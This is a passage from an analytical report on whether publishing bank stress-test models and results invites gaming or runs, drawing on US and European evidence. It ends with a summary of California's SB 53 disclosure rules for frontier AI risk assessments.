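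OFHEO was also poorly placed to confront the companies it regulated. Frame and colleagues report that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress set OFHEO's budget every year, and after OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, an early version of its 2005 budget withheld the money until the agency had a new director. A regulator this weak might have left the model unchanged even if it had been secret.

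Other faults had little to do with publication. The law required OFHEO to base the severity of the test on a past regional downturn, which limited how harsh the scenario could be. The test also counted only mortgages that the companies already held, although more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002 Congress's audit office advised OFHEO not to include future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. Outsiders could read all of this for years, and some eminent ones praised the test. That is a reason to be less hopeful that publishing a test will lead someone to find its errors.

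There is little sign that the companies gamed the test. Frame and colleagues argue that publication let the companies take risks the model missed, but they measured the model's forecasting errors, not how the companies responded to it. The model ignored borrowers' credit scores and paperwork, so gaming should have shown up there. The 10th-percentile credit score among new borrowers did fall, from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. Loans with incomplete paperwork also became more common, though lenders may just have started recording them. Frame and colleagues call the overall decline in lending standards relatively modest.

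The companies also had little to gain from gaming the test. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's stress test requirement stayed below 2% of assets, while a separate legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%, so lowering the stress test requirement would not have freed any capital. Large US banks with buffers above the 2.5% floor have more reason to game their tests.

The case is therefore better evidence for Barr's fear that published models go stale than for his fear of gaming. The Fed has partly dealt with staleness, because its 2025 proposal exempted routine data updates, the kind OFHEO never made, from public comment. Adding a variable such as local unemployment, the second step in the table, would probably count as a material change and have to wait for public comment. That step more than doubles the required capital.

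### The recession hedges of the late 2010s

The short-term hedges that Barr described are the clearest reported case of gaming in the US stress test. A bank might buy one because it can cost less than the capital it replaces. Suppose Bank A pays $50 million for three months of protection that pays out $5 billion if share prices fall by half. The test assumes such a fall, so the hedge cuts both Bank A's projected losses and its required capital by $5 billion. If shareholders expect a 10% return, that capital would cost the bank $500 million a year, while four three-month hedges would cost $200 million.

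Bank A gains as long as no real recession begins. If one does, sellers of protection might charge $2 billion for the next three months. The bank would then have to pay far more than it planned or go through the rest of the recession unprotected, with $5 billion less capital than it would otherwise have had.

Banks gamed the tests even when the Fed kept its equations secret and released the scenario after the balance sheet date. They only had to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession with a crash in share prices. Publishing a draft scenario in October, also after the balance sheet date, would not help them much more.

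Barr also said that supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges through ordinary supervision. This gives some support to Guynn and Covas, who want the Fed to punish or ignore suspicious trades instead of hiding the test. But a cheap option that pays out only in a stress scenario is fairly easy to spot, and Barr didn't say how many banks bought one or how long supervisors took to act. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, which could be small next to the $708 billion in losses projected for all banks in 2026.

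### Balance sheets around the test date

To detect window dressing, a researcher has to find a change that appears around the balance sheet date and then reverses. Suppose Bank A's capital ratio is 12% in September, 12.4% on 31 December and 12% again in March. If this pattern recurs every year, and only at banks that take the test, Bank A is probably window dressing. If its ratio rises to 12.4% and stays there, the bank has become safer, whatever its motive.

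An earlier version of *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that banks that took the tests cut their dividends significantly more than banks that did not, according to Sahin (2020). A lower dividend leaves more money in the bank, so these cuts are a real improvement if they last. The buffer formula now encourages them too.

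The two groups differ in other ways. The Fed tests only large banks, which may have cut dividends for reasons unrelated to the test, such as heavier losses in the 2008 crisis. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, tried to address this problem by using the Fed's rule for choosing which banks to test. She found that banks met higher capital ratios by issuing new equity. A bank can't easily issue shares in December and buy them all back in January, so this looks more like compliance than window dressing.

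Neither finding rules out temporary changes in what banks own. A bank can sell risky securities just before the balance sheet date and buy them back afterwards without changing its dividend or issuing shares.

### How predictable the secret test was

Banks could predict much of the old test's outcome without seeing its equations. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the results of the 18 banks that took the Fed's tests in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Projected losses by bank and loan type had a correlation of 0.96 between the 2012 and 2013 tests and 0.99 between the 2013 and 2014 tests, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

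Those figures exaggerate the predictability, because a bank with a huge credit card business will have large card losses every year. Loss rates remove the effect of size:

| Projected loss rates | 2012 to 2013 | 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Main mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| All types of loan together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

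Goldman Sachs's business loans had a projected loss rate of almost 50% in 2013. Excluding this extreme figure raises the values in the last row to 0.84 and 0.90.

High correlations can arise without gaming, because a bank that keeps making the same loans will get similar results from similar scenarios. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that a bank that can predict a test can also adapt to it, and may take on new risks that are harder to detect. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, cite a 2016 study by Gallardo and colleagues, which found that more sophisticated banks managed their spare capital more aggressively as results became easier to estimate. This fits Barr's prediction that banks will hold less capital above their requirements.

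A bank can predict its test result more easily than it can predict how a new loan would change that result. If Bank A's projected loss rate on credit cards was 17% last year, it can guess 17% for next year. But it needs the equations to work out how much the rate would fall if it lent to people with credit scores of 635 instead of 625.

A bank's buffer also depends on more than loan losses. The correlation for projected pre-tax income, as a share of assets, was only 0.72 between 2013 and 2014, largely because of one bank, Ally. Covas found large swings in buffers between 2020 and 2023, which suggests that banks could not always forecast their buffers, the number they cared about most.

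### European banks and their own models

European banks can game the test in a way that US banks can't, because they run most of the loss models themselves. They also see the scenario before they finish their projections, so a bank could adjust its model to suit the scenario without changing its loans.

Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for signs of this in the 2014 and 2016 European tests. From the loss rates that the European Banking Authority publishes, they estimated how projected losses at each of 50 banks responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation. They did this separately for the two tests, then applied each year's estimated models to the other year's adverse scenario and loans:

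| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| **2014 models** | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| **2016 models** | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each set of models produced the smaller loss in the test banks used it for. If banks had simply made their models more lenient, the 2016 models would have produced smaller losses in both tests. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been about a third higher.

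The changes were also largest where banks had the most to gain. If the new scenario would have raised one bank's losses by 10% more than another's, the first bank's model changes typically lowered its losses by about 13% more. This held after Niepmann and Stebunovs accounted for changes in the riskiness of banks' loans. Keeping the old models would have added losses averaging 15% of capital at the ten banks that benefited most, and 1.7% across all 50.

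Investors seem to have been sceptical too. When the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had most reduced their projected losses, but the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also rose more. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements and did not believe the loans had become safer.

Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, checked these results for the European Central Bank. He found the same pattern among euro area banks, but less than half as strong. He then looked at the projections banks first submitted, before supervisors challenged them. If banks were gaming the test, the pattern should have been stronger in those projections. It was stronger in two of his four versions, but too weak to distinguish from chance in the other two.

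Kok's main doubt was about the estimated models, which he pointed out are not independent of changes in the scenario. Suppose a bank never changes its model and projects losses of €10 billion in both the 2014 and 2016 tests. A researcher slightly misjudges the 2014 model and calculates that it would have produced losses of €12 billion in the 2016 scenario. That error makes it look as if the harsher scenario would have added €2 billion in losses, giving the bank a motive to game the test, and as if the bank then changed its model to remove exactly that amount.

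When Kok counted only changes in how strongly a bank's losses responded to the economy, the pattern was weak. It disappeared when he used any of five other sets of economic variables, and with two of them it reversed. He was sympathetic to the idea that banks behave strategically but doubted that the paper could support strong conclusions. Niepmann and Stebunovs published a later version in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024.

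### What happened when the European projections met reality

Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, tested whether banks' projections were accurate. The adverse scenario never happened, so they couldn't compare its projected losses with actual ones. They used the 2014 stress test results to estimate how each bank's losses depended on the economy. They then put in the actual growth, inflation and unemployment figures for 2014 and 2015, and compared the predicted losses with those the banks reported.

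On average across all the banks, the predictions were neither too high nor too low. If gaming had been widespread and crude, actual losses should have been consistently higher than predicted. The predictions also explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses differed from their own baseline projections in 2014, and 21% in 2015. Camara and colleagues found no sign that large banks or state-owned banks had underestimated their losses more than others.

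The study did find a bias in countries whose banks were already weak. Losses there were higher than predicted relative to other countries, most clearly in Italy and less so in Spain. Weak banks have more to gain from a flattering projection, but their supervisors may also have been reluctant to expose them, and the results fit either explanation.

The 2011 test did much worse. Its results predicted little beyond what was already in banks' baseline projections, which were too optimistic. National supervisors played a larger part in checking the 2011 test, whereas the European Central Bank oversaw the checks in 2014. The stronger checking in 2014 may have made it harder for banks to present themselves too favorably. By then, governments also had better ways to rescue failing banks, so supervisors had less to fear from bad results. The 2011 data were less detailed, so any comparison is rough.

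Camara and colleagues' finding that the projections were accurate is consistent with Niepmann and Stebunovs. The European economy grew in 2014 and 2015, so Camara and colleagues mostly tested the models in fairly normal conditions. A bank could project ordinary losses honestly and still choose a model that was lenient in the adverse scenario, which is the one that affects its capital.

### The case that gaming has been limited

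A good deal of this evidence supports the view that banks have not gamed the tests much. The best-documented published test failed mainly because its regulator left it unchanged. Supervisors caught the recession hedges. Tested banks cut dividends and issued shares, both of which make a bank safer, and the European projections were accurate on average. Covas's argument that banks can't easily reshape their lending to suit a model would explain why researchers have found so little gaming.

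Even Barr credits the stress test with helping to raise large US banks' capital ratios from roughly 5% after the financial crisis to 12% or more. In early results, Kok and two colleagues found that new defaults fell at tested banks relative to untested ones after the 2016 European test. That relative fall would be unexpected if the tested banks were mainly learning to fool the test.

This is a reasonable reading of the past, but US banks did not have the equations then. The record is less reassuring where a bank can calculate how much capital each loan will require. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2016 study by Behn and colleagues of German banks that gained permission to set capital requirements with their own risk models. Loans made under the new system required less capital than other loans, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. Those banks controlled their models as well as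 knowing them, so they had more room to game the requirements than a US bank has to game the stress test today. Banks have probably gamed the US test only modestly so far, but that is weak evidence of what they will do with 21 published models.

### What a test of the new US rules would look like

Comparing headline results from before and after the Fed released its equations won't show whether banks game the test, because projected losses could also fall if the scenario were milder, the model changed or loans became safer. The 2026 test is also a poor baseline, because its balance sheets date from ten weeks after the release. The most recent good baseline is the 2025 test, which used balance sheets from the end of 2024.

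The Fed could separate these causes by running old and new loans through the same model and the same scenario. It would then need a second estimate of risk that banks can't see, such as a private model. Suppose it did this for Bank A and found:

| Projected losses in the same scenario | Loans held at the end of 2024 | Loans held in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Published model** | $72 billion | $66 billion |
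| **Private model** | $72 billion | $71 billion |

Bank A's improvement is $6 billion under the published model but only $1 billion under the private one. The other $5 billion could be gaming, or the private model could be wrong. The Fed could check which by tracking the loans. If Bank A moved from a loan category with a projected loss rate of 9% to one with a projected rate of 4%, and the new loans defaulted as often as the old ones, the improvement was not real.

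The Fed would also have to rule out changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose, as in Tarullo's example, a published model treats borrowers very differently on either side of a credit score of 630. If banks are gaming it, lending should start to bunch just above 630 after October 2025. It should not bunch there in earlier years, or at banks too small to take the test. If lending bunched there at all banks, that would suggest some other cause, such as a new way of calculating credit scores.

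To detect window dressing, the Fed could compare banks' holdings in August, on the September balance sheet date and in November. If risky assets dipped every September, but only at tested banks, the pattern would be hard to explain in any other way.

Only the Fed has the loan records for most of this work, so it would have to do the study itself or give independent researchers confidential access. The full results would take time, because banks hold many mortgages for years, even though they replace credit card lending quickly, and because defaults in a healthy economy are an imperfect guide to losses in a severe recession. Researchers could see loans bunching around a cutoff in the equations within a year or two, long before anyone knows how those loans perform in a crisis.

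## Whether published results calm or alarm investors

Barr and Tarullo would keep the details of the stress test from banks, but they still want the Fed to publish each bank's result. Publishing results is risky too. A bank that learns privately that it is short of capital has time to raise more. If its creditors find out at the same time, they may withdraw their money first, and a bank that loses its funding can fail even if most of its loans are sound.

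Regulators risked alarming investors when they published bank stress test results in the US in 2009 and in Europe in 2010 and 2011. The US test helped restore confidence, but several banks that passed the European tests soon needed rescuing.

### The US test of 2009

By early 2009 investors expected heavy losses at US banks but could not tell how heavy. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Bernanke (2009) blamed the loss of confidence partly on this unusually wide range of possible losses. On 10 February the Treasury announced that regulators would test the 19 largest banks, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets.

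More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks on the test. Each bank estimated its own losses and income, first in the recession that forecasters expected and then in a deeper one. The examiners challenged these figures, compared them across banks and changed many of them. They then worked out how much capital each bank needed at the time to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, even in the deeper recession. Each bank also had to meet a 6% target for a broader measure of capital.

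The regulators published the results on 7 May. In the deeper recession, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in any two years since 1920. Ten of the banks together needed another $185 billion of common equity. They had already covered $110 billion of this, mostly by raising or arranging capital since the end of 2008, and still had to find $75 billion. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that Bank of America needed the most, $33.9 billion, followed by Wells Fargo with $13.7 billion and the car lender GMAC with $11.5 billion.

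The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere. It could afford to, because Congress had already given it $700 billion for the crisis, as Judge points out.

Nine of the ten met the November deadline without that help. According to the Federal Reserve (2009), the ten banks issued $39 billion of new shares and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares into common equity, and gained $9 billion from selling businesses and other assets. Converting preferred shares brings in no new money, but common equity absorbs losses better.

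GMAC was the exception. The Treasury gave it $3.79 billion, less than the $5.6 billion the Fed had expected in May, according to F&I Magazine's *GMAC Financial Services Announces Capital and Strategic Actions*. The money came from a separate programme for the car industry. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the Treasury never invested through the programme it had created to fund capital shortfalls found by the test.

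Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, calls the test remarkably successful. Bank shares recovered after the results, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. Bank executives, rating agencies and regulators also told GAO that publication had strengthened confidence. But in the same months the government was guaranteeing bank debt and the Fed was lending on a huge scale, and the economy began to recover that summer. The recovery in bank shares alone can't show how much the test contributed.

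Some critics had called the scenario too mild. GAO checked by comparing the banks' 2009 losses with half of the two-year projections. The banks lost 1.9% on ordinary mortgages, against a projected 3.5% to 4.25%, and 10.1% on credit cards, slightly above the projected 9% to 10%. Total losses were generally lower than projected, so the projections were not too lenient, at least for that first year.

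### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 European supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, and together they needed just €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland asked the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of losses at its banks.

The newly created EBA ran the next test in 2011, and eight of 90 banks failed it. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July but needed a government rescue in October. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing and could not replace it when lenders became worried. A test of capital does not measure that risk. The US test did not measure it either, as Bernanke acknowledged, but the US government was guaranteeing much of what US banks borrowed.

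Goldstein and Sapra (2013) review the economic theory on publishing results in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* They write that the first European test did little to improve the supervisors' reputation. They argue that the US test worked partly because regulators had said in advance what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do, and how regulators would respond. Outsiders could then hold the regulators to these commitments.

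European supervisors were in a harder position because each government was responsible for rescuing its own banks, and the Irish government could barely afford to. A supervisor that failed a large bank on the test might have started a crisis that its government could not pay to stop. Investors could see this, so they learned little when a bank passed.

### How investors reacted

Economists use event studies to find out whether investors learned anything from a set of results. They estimate how a bank's shares would normally have moved on the day the results came out, given how the market moved, and compare this with what happened. If a bank's shares normally match the market, and they rise 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 3 percentage points are an "abnormal return". Large abnormal returns suggest that the results contained news.

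Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, studied the 2009 US test. They compared the ten banks that needed capital with the nine that did not, around four announcements:

| Date in 2009 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 10 February | There will be a stress test, and the Treasury will offer capital |
| 23–25 February | The terms of the Treasury's offer; Bernanke says the results will not be used to nationalise banks |
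| Late April | How the test works |
| 7 May | The results |

Share prices of the weaker and stronger banks had diverged before the first announcement, so investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital. But the weaker banks' shares rose relative to the stronger banks' when the results came out. Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, writes that he and his co-authors had expected the opposite.

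They suspected that the shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared. If investors had expected a bank to need $20 billion and it needed only $12 billion, the result was good news. To estimate what investors had expected, they used each bank's abnormal return in late February, since the terms of a rescue should matter only to banks that might need one. After accounting for these expectations, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had significantly lower returns on 7 May. Investors had already known which banks were weak, but they learned from the test how weak those banks were.

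The estimate of investors' expectations is indirect, and 19 banks make a small sample. Still, the weaker banks' shares rose in late February, when the government explained what it would do for them, more than two months before it published any results.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, examined nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed published its assessments. Earlier studies had found significant average returns on some dates but not on others. However, the average can be zero even when investors have learned a lot, for example if half the bank stocks rise 3% and half fall 3%. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner therefore measured the size of each bank's abnormal return, regardless of direction.

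By this measure, tested banks' shares moved unusually far on most of the nine dates. On a typical date, trading in their shares was also more than 1% higher than expected. The cost of insuring their debt moved by over 4% relative to an index, but that difference was statistically significant only in 2009. Reactions were largest for banks with more debt or riskier businesses. Shares in large untested banks also moved, especially those that usually rose and fell with tested banks' shares, so investors seem to have learned something about the whole industry.

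Even the 2011 European test gave investors new information. The EBA released about 3,400 figures for each of the 90 banks, and Petrella and Resti (2013) compared data from the release with share prices in *Supervisors as information producers*. They found that investors had not been able to predict the results, and that investors reacted to how vulnerable each bank looked in the simulated downturn. A bank's holdings of government bonds seemed to matter when they looked at them alone, but not after they accounted for other differences between banks.

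Stress test results can inform investors without calming them. An analyst who distrusted the EBA's verdict on Dexia could still use the published figures to reach a different one.

*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* uses a different measure, how much credit rating agencies disagree about the same bank. Between 2009 and 2019, the agencies disagreed less after the US published its stress test results. Disagreement fell most for heavily indebted, systemically important banks that had failed the test. A regulator worried about alarming investors would most want to withhold the results of these banks.

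### Banks that can borrow only as a group

Goldstein and Sapra believe that publishing results is beneficial overall, but they describe four ways it can do harm. The first is the Hirshleifer effect, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. People can insure each other against a misfortune only while nobody knows who will suffer it. Once everyone knows which house will burn down, for example, its owner can't buy fire insurance.

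Suppose four banks each owe depositors $100 million tomorrow. In a year, three of them will have assets worth $110 million and the fourth will have assets worth $80 million, but neither the banks nor their lenders know which one that is. The four can borrow $400 million together, because their combined assets will be worth $410 million. They repay their depositors and all survive.

If a regulator names the weak bank first, the other three no longer want to share a loan with it, and nobody will lend it $100 million against assets worth $80 million. It has to sell those assets quickly for $50 million, and its depositors lose half their money. The total value of the four banks' assets falls from $410 million to $380 million, even though naming the bank did not change its loans.

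In a crisis the same reasoning can favour publication. Suppose two of the four banks are weak. The four banks' combined assets will be worth only $380 million, so nobody will lend the group $400 million. Without published results, lenders can't tell which banks are sound, so each of the four has to sell its assets at a loss of $30 million.

If the regulator names one weak bank, the other three have assets worth exactly $300 million and can borrow the $300 million they need. Lenders know that one of the three is weak, but not which one. If the regulator names both, only the two sound banks can borrow.

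| Banks the regulator names | Total value with one weak bank | Total value with two weak banks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $410 million | $260 million |
| One weak bank | $380 million | $350 million |
| Both weak banks | – | $320 million |

Goldstein and Leitner (2018) analyse this trade-off in general in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In the basic version of their theory, the regulator should disclose nothing when banks are sound on average. When they are not, it should reveal just enough for the remaining group to borrow. If a bank already knows it is sound, it may refuse to share a loan with weaker ones, so the regulator has to reveal more to keep the best banks in the group.

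The rule would be hard to follow because a regulator would have to identify two weak banks, name only one, and defend its silence about the other when that bank got into trouble.

### When publication itself is a signal

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta reach a similar conclusion about good and bad times through a different argument, as Goldstein and Sapra explain. In their theory, creditors who know nothing about individual banks judge them all by the state of the banking system. In good times, creditors leave their money where it is, so publishing results can only start a run on the weak banks. In bad times, they would run on every bank, but publishing results lets the strong ones keep their funding.

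The theory also explains why a regulator might withhold results in a crisis, when publishing them would help most. If the regulator knows more than creditors about the system as a whole, creditors may take a decision to publish as a sign that things are bad.

A fixed timetable avoids this problem. The Fed has to publish results every year, so creditors can't infer anything from the fact that it published. The drawback is that the Fed also publishes in good times, when, according to both theories, naming weak banks does more harm than good.

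There is little sign of that harm so far. If publication had destroyed risk sharing, tested banks might have borrowed from and lent to other banks less, but Flannery and colleagues found that they did not. Apart from 2009, though, the study covered fairly calm years in which few banks failed. *The dark side of stress tests* presents a theory in which disclosure lowers risk-adjusted profits at a substantial share of banks, with larger effects at systemically important ones, and reports supporting evidence from the 2011 and 2014 tests.

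### Creditors who watch each other

A creditor deciding whether to leave money in a bank has to consider both the bank's loans and what other creditors will do. If enough of them withdraw their money, even a sound bank can run out of cash. Each creditor knows that the others have seen a published result, so creditors give it more attention than its accuracy warrants.

Goldstein and Sapra explain this with a formula from a 2002 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin:

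*Weight on a creditor's own research = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + a]*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the published result, *b* is the accuracy of the creditor's own research, and *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the creditor wants to do what others do. Suppose a creditor estimates that a bank's capital ratio would fall to 9% in a recession, while the regulator's published figure is 6%, and the two are equally accurate. If *r* is zero, the creditor weights the two figures equally and acts as if the ratio would fall to 7.5%. If *r* is 0.5, the creditor gives its own estimate only a third of the weight and acts as if the ratio would fall to 7%.

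A change to Argentina's credit registry in 1998 produced some evidence of this. The registry had shared banks' assessments only of borrowers that owed more than $200,000. When it announced that it would cover 540,000 smaller borrowers too, lenders that already had bad news about one of them lent that borrower less. These lenders knew that others would soon learn the bad news, though they had learned nothing new about the borrower themselves.

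The effect should be strongest at banks with short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell, and many small creditors. On the day in 2009 when the 19 banks received their results, Hennessey raised a related worry in *Should bank stress test results be public?* that publication might hurt a bank healthy enough to survive, just because it ranked among the weakest.

Goldstein and Sapra recommend publishing a bank's result only when the regulator is confident in it, and announcing the remedy along with any bad news. Publishing only combined figures for all banks would avoid most of the problem, because errors about individual banks tend to cancel out. But creditors could then no longer pressure a particular bank that takes too much risk.

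### Short-term profits and silent traders

The other two harms on Goldstein and Sapra's list concern bank managers and traders. Managers may choose loans that look good in the next published result. Suppose one set of loans would earn $60 million this year and $40 million next year, while another would earn $40 million and then $70 million. The second set is worth more, but if investors see only this year's earnings and can't tell which loans the bank chose, the first set makes the bank look healthier, so a manager worried about this year's share price may pick it.

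Publishing stress test results may also lead traders to do less research. A hedge fund that spends a month studying a bank's loans hopes to profit from knowing more than other investors, and its trades push the share price closer to what the bank is worth. Regulators use those prices. In November 2008, a collapse in Citigroup's shares preceded the US government's decision to guarantee up to $306 billion of its assets and put another $20 billion into the bank. If the Fed publishes what the hedge fund would have found, the research is no longer profitable, and the Fed learns less from share prices.

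Publication also makes trading less risky, which could encourage traders to act on whatever else they know. Goldstein and Sapra therefore think results are most useful when they cover things traders could not discover themselves.

Flannery and colleagues looked for both harms and found neither. After the Fed began publishing results, more analysts followed the tested banks, and the analysts' earnings forecasts were no less accurate. Tested banks did not significantly change their mix of loans in response to the results. But the study used only totals for broad types of loan, so it could not have detected a shift within credit card lending like the one in Tarullo's example.

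### What banks tell their examiners

Examiners get much of their information from bank managers, who may say less if they expect their answers to be published. In 1999 Andrew Hove, vice chairman of the agency that insures US bank deposits, told Congress that banks need to know their information will stay strictly confidential.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) shows that keeping results secret has a drawback too. Even if the regulator publishes nothing, investors notice when it makes a bank raise capital. A weak bank will therefore admit its problems privately to the regulator only if the regulator sometimes doesn't make it raise capital.

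Suppose the regulator demands more capital only from weak banks, and detects a false claim to be strong 70% of the time. A weak bank that lies then escapes the demand 30% of the time. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator has to exempt at least 30% of the banks that admit they are weak. Those banks then operate with too little capital, and investors, who know this, charge more to lend to them.

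If the checks catch only 20% of false claims, the regulator has to let off 80% of the banks that confess. Hearing the truth is then of little use, because the regulator can hardly act on it. Berlin concludes that publication is more likely to be best when the regulator's own model is inaccurate. The argument depends on the regulator being unable to punish lying severely, since severe punishment would get honest answers without letting any bank off.

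Candor from banks mattered a great deal in 2009, when the test started from their own estimates, and it still does in Europe. It matters less in today's US test because the Fed runs its own models on data that banks must report.

### The pandemic results of 2020

In June 2020 Cecchetti and Schoenholtz followed up their open letter with a *Financial Times* article, *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows, It Will Backfire*, attacking the Fed's plan for combined pandemic results. They wrote that "the main point of a supervisory stress test is disclosure", and expected the plan to backfire by weakening the credibility of the whole test.

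The Fed went ahead and published each bank's result in the yearly test, whose scenario dated from before the pandemic. But for the pandemic analysis, it said only that several banks, which it did not name, would come close to their minimum capital in the worse cases. It also stopped all the large banks from buying back shares and capped their dividends, so investors could not identify the weak banks from the restrictions.

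This is close to what Goldstein and Sapra recommend for protecting the system as a whole. In the example of the four banks, it means keeping them in one group. This works if investors think the group is sound on average. If they don't, they will avoid every bank that might be one of the "several", and the sound banks will suffer because the regulator didn't name the weak ones. The Fed also ran this analysis outside its yearly timetable, so investors could wonder what it was hiding.

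No run followed, and in December the Fed published bank-by-bank results from a second test with pandemic scenarios. That does not prove Cecchetti and Schoenholtz wrong, because investors had little reason to run whatever the Fed published. Banks had entered the pandemic with far more capital than in 2008, and the government was giving enormous support to households, businesses and financial markets. For the same reasons, naming the banks in June would probably have been safer than the Fed feared.

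### Having the means to contain bad news

Judge argues that bank regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they have the tools to contain the damage. In 2009 they could run a rigorous test because the Treasury could recapitalise any bank that failed it. If the Treasury had not had the money, announcing that Bank of America needed $33.9 billion might have caused the collapse the test was meant to prevent. GAO reports that observers also warned that publishing sensitive results without federal capital available could lead to runs on weaker banks.

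The history of the European tests fits this explanation. Supervisors with little money behind them passed banks that were about to fail. Camara and colleagues found the 2014 test more accurate, and by then governments had better ways to deal with failing banks. But the 2014 test also had stricter checks and more detailed data, so money was not the only difference.

Withholding information about banks' losses can also be expensive. In the 1980s many US savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, were insolvent because they paid depositors more interest than they earned on old loans. Accounting rules let them record those loans at their original value, which hid the losses. Goldstein and Sapra think that market prices would have exposed the problem much earlier and made it cheaper to fix. But the fund that insured the associations' deposits lacked the money to close them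 all, so the authorities had their own reason not to examine the losses too closely.

A government guarantee weakens one argument for publication, which is that creditors will put pressure on weak banks. Creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to care which banks are weak. The 2009 test limited this problem by having banks seek money from private investors first and offering public money only to those that could not raise enough. The offer made it safe to publish the shortfalls, and nine of the ten banks that fell short did not need it.

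## What has to be published about frontier AI assessments

California requires the largest developers of frontier AI models to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise something similar, and New York's version of the California law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to publish its test tasks or the transcripts behind its findings. The US federal government finished its own voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 and has refused to release it.

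### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

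- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer has to publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework that describes its general approach, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

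The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

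SB 53 does not specify how detailed these summaries must be. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill added that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

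This duty to explain does not clearly cover information that a developer leaves out of its summary. Suppose a developer, Lab A, has a 200-page internal assessment and publishes a five-page summary. Lab A has to justify the redaction if it blacks out the number of volunteers in one of its trials, but if the summary never mentions the number, Lab A has redacted nothing and may not have to explain the omission.

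California doesn't routinely receive the full assessment either. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand it in an investigation. The law's whistleblower rules also forbid developers to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, or to punish them for doing so.

The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A large developer has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly's analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. Both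 kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law.

California's legislature passed many more AI bills in 2026, on subjects from employment to chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Two of them could affect who checks a developer's work. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. These auditors could read material that developers don't publish in system cards.

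### The EU's code of practice

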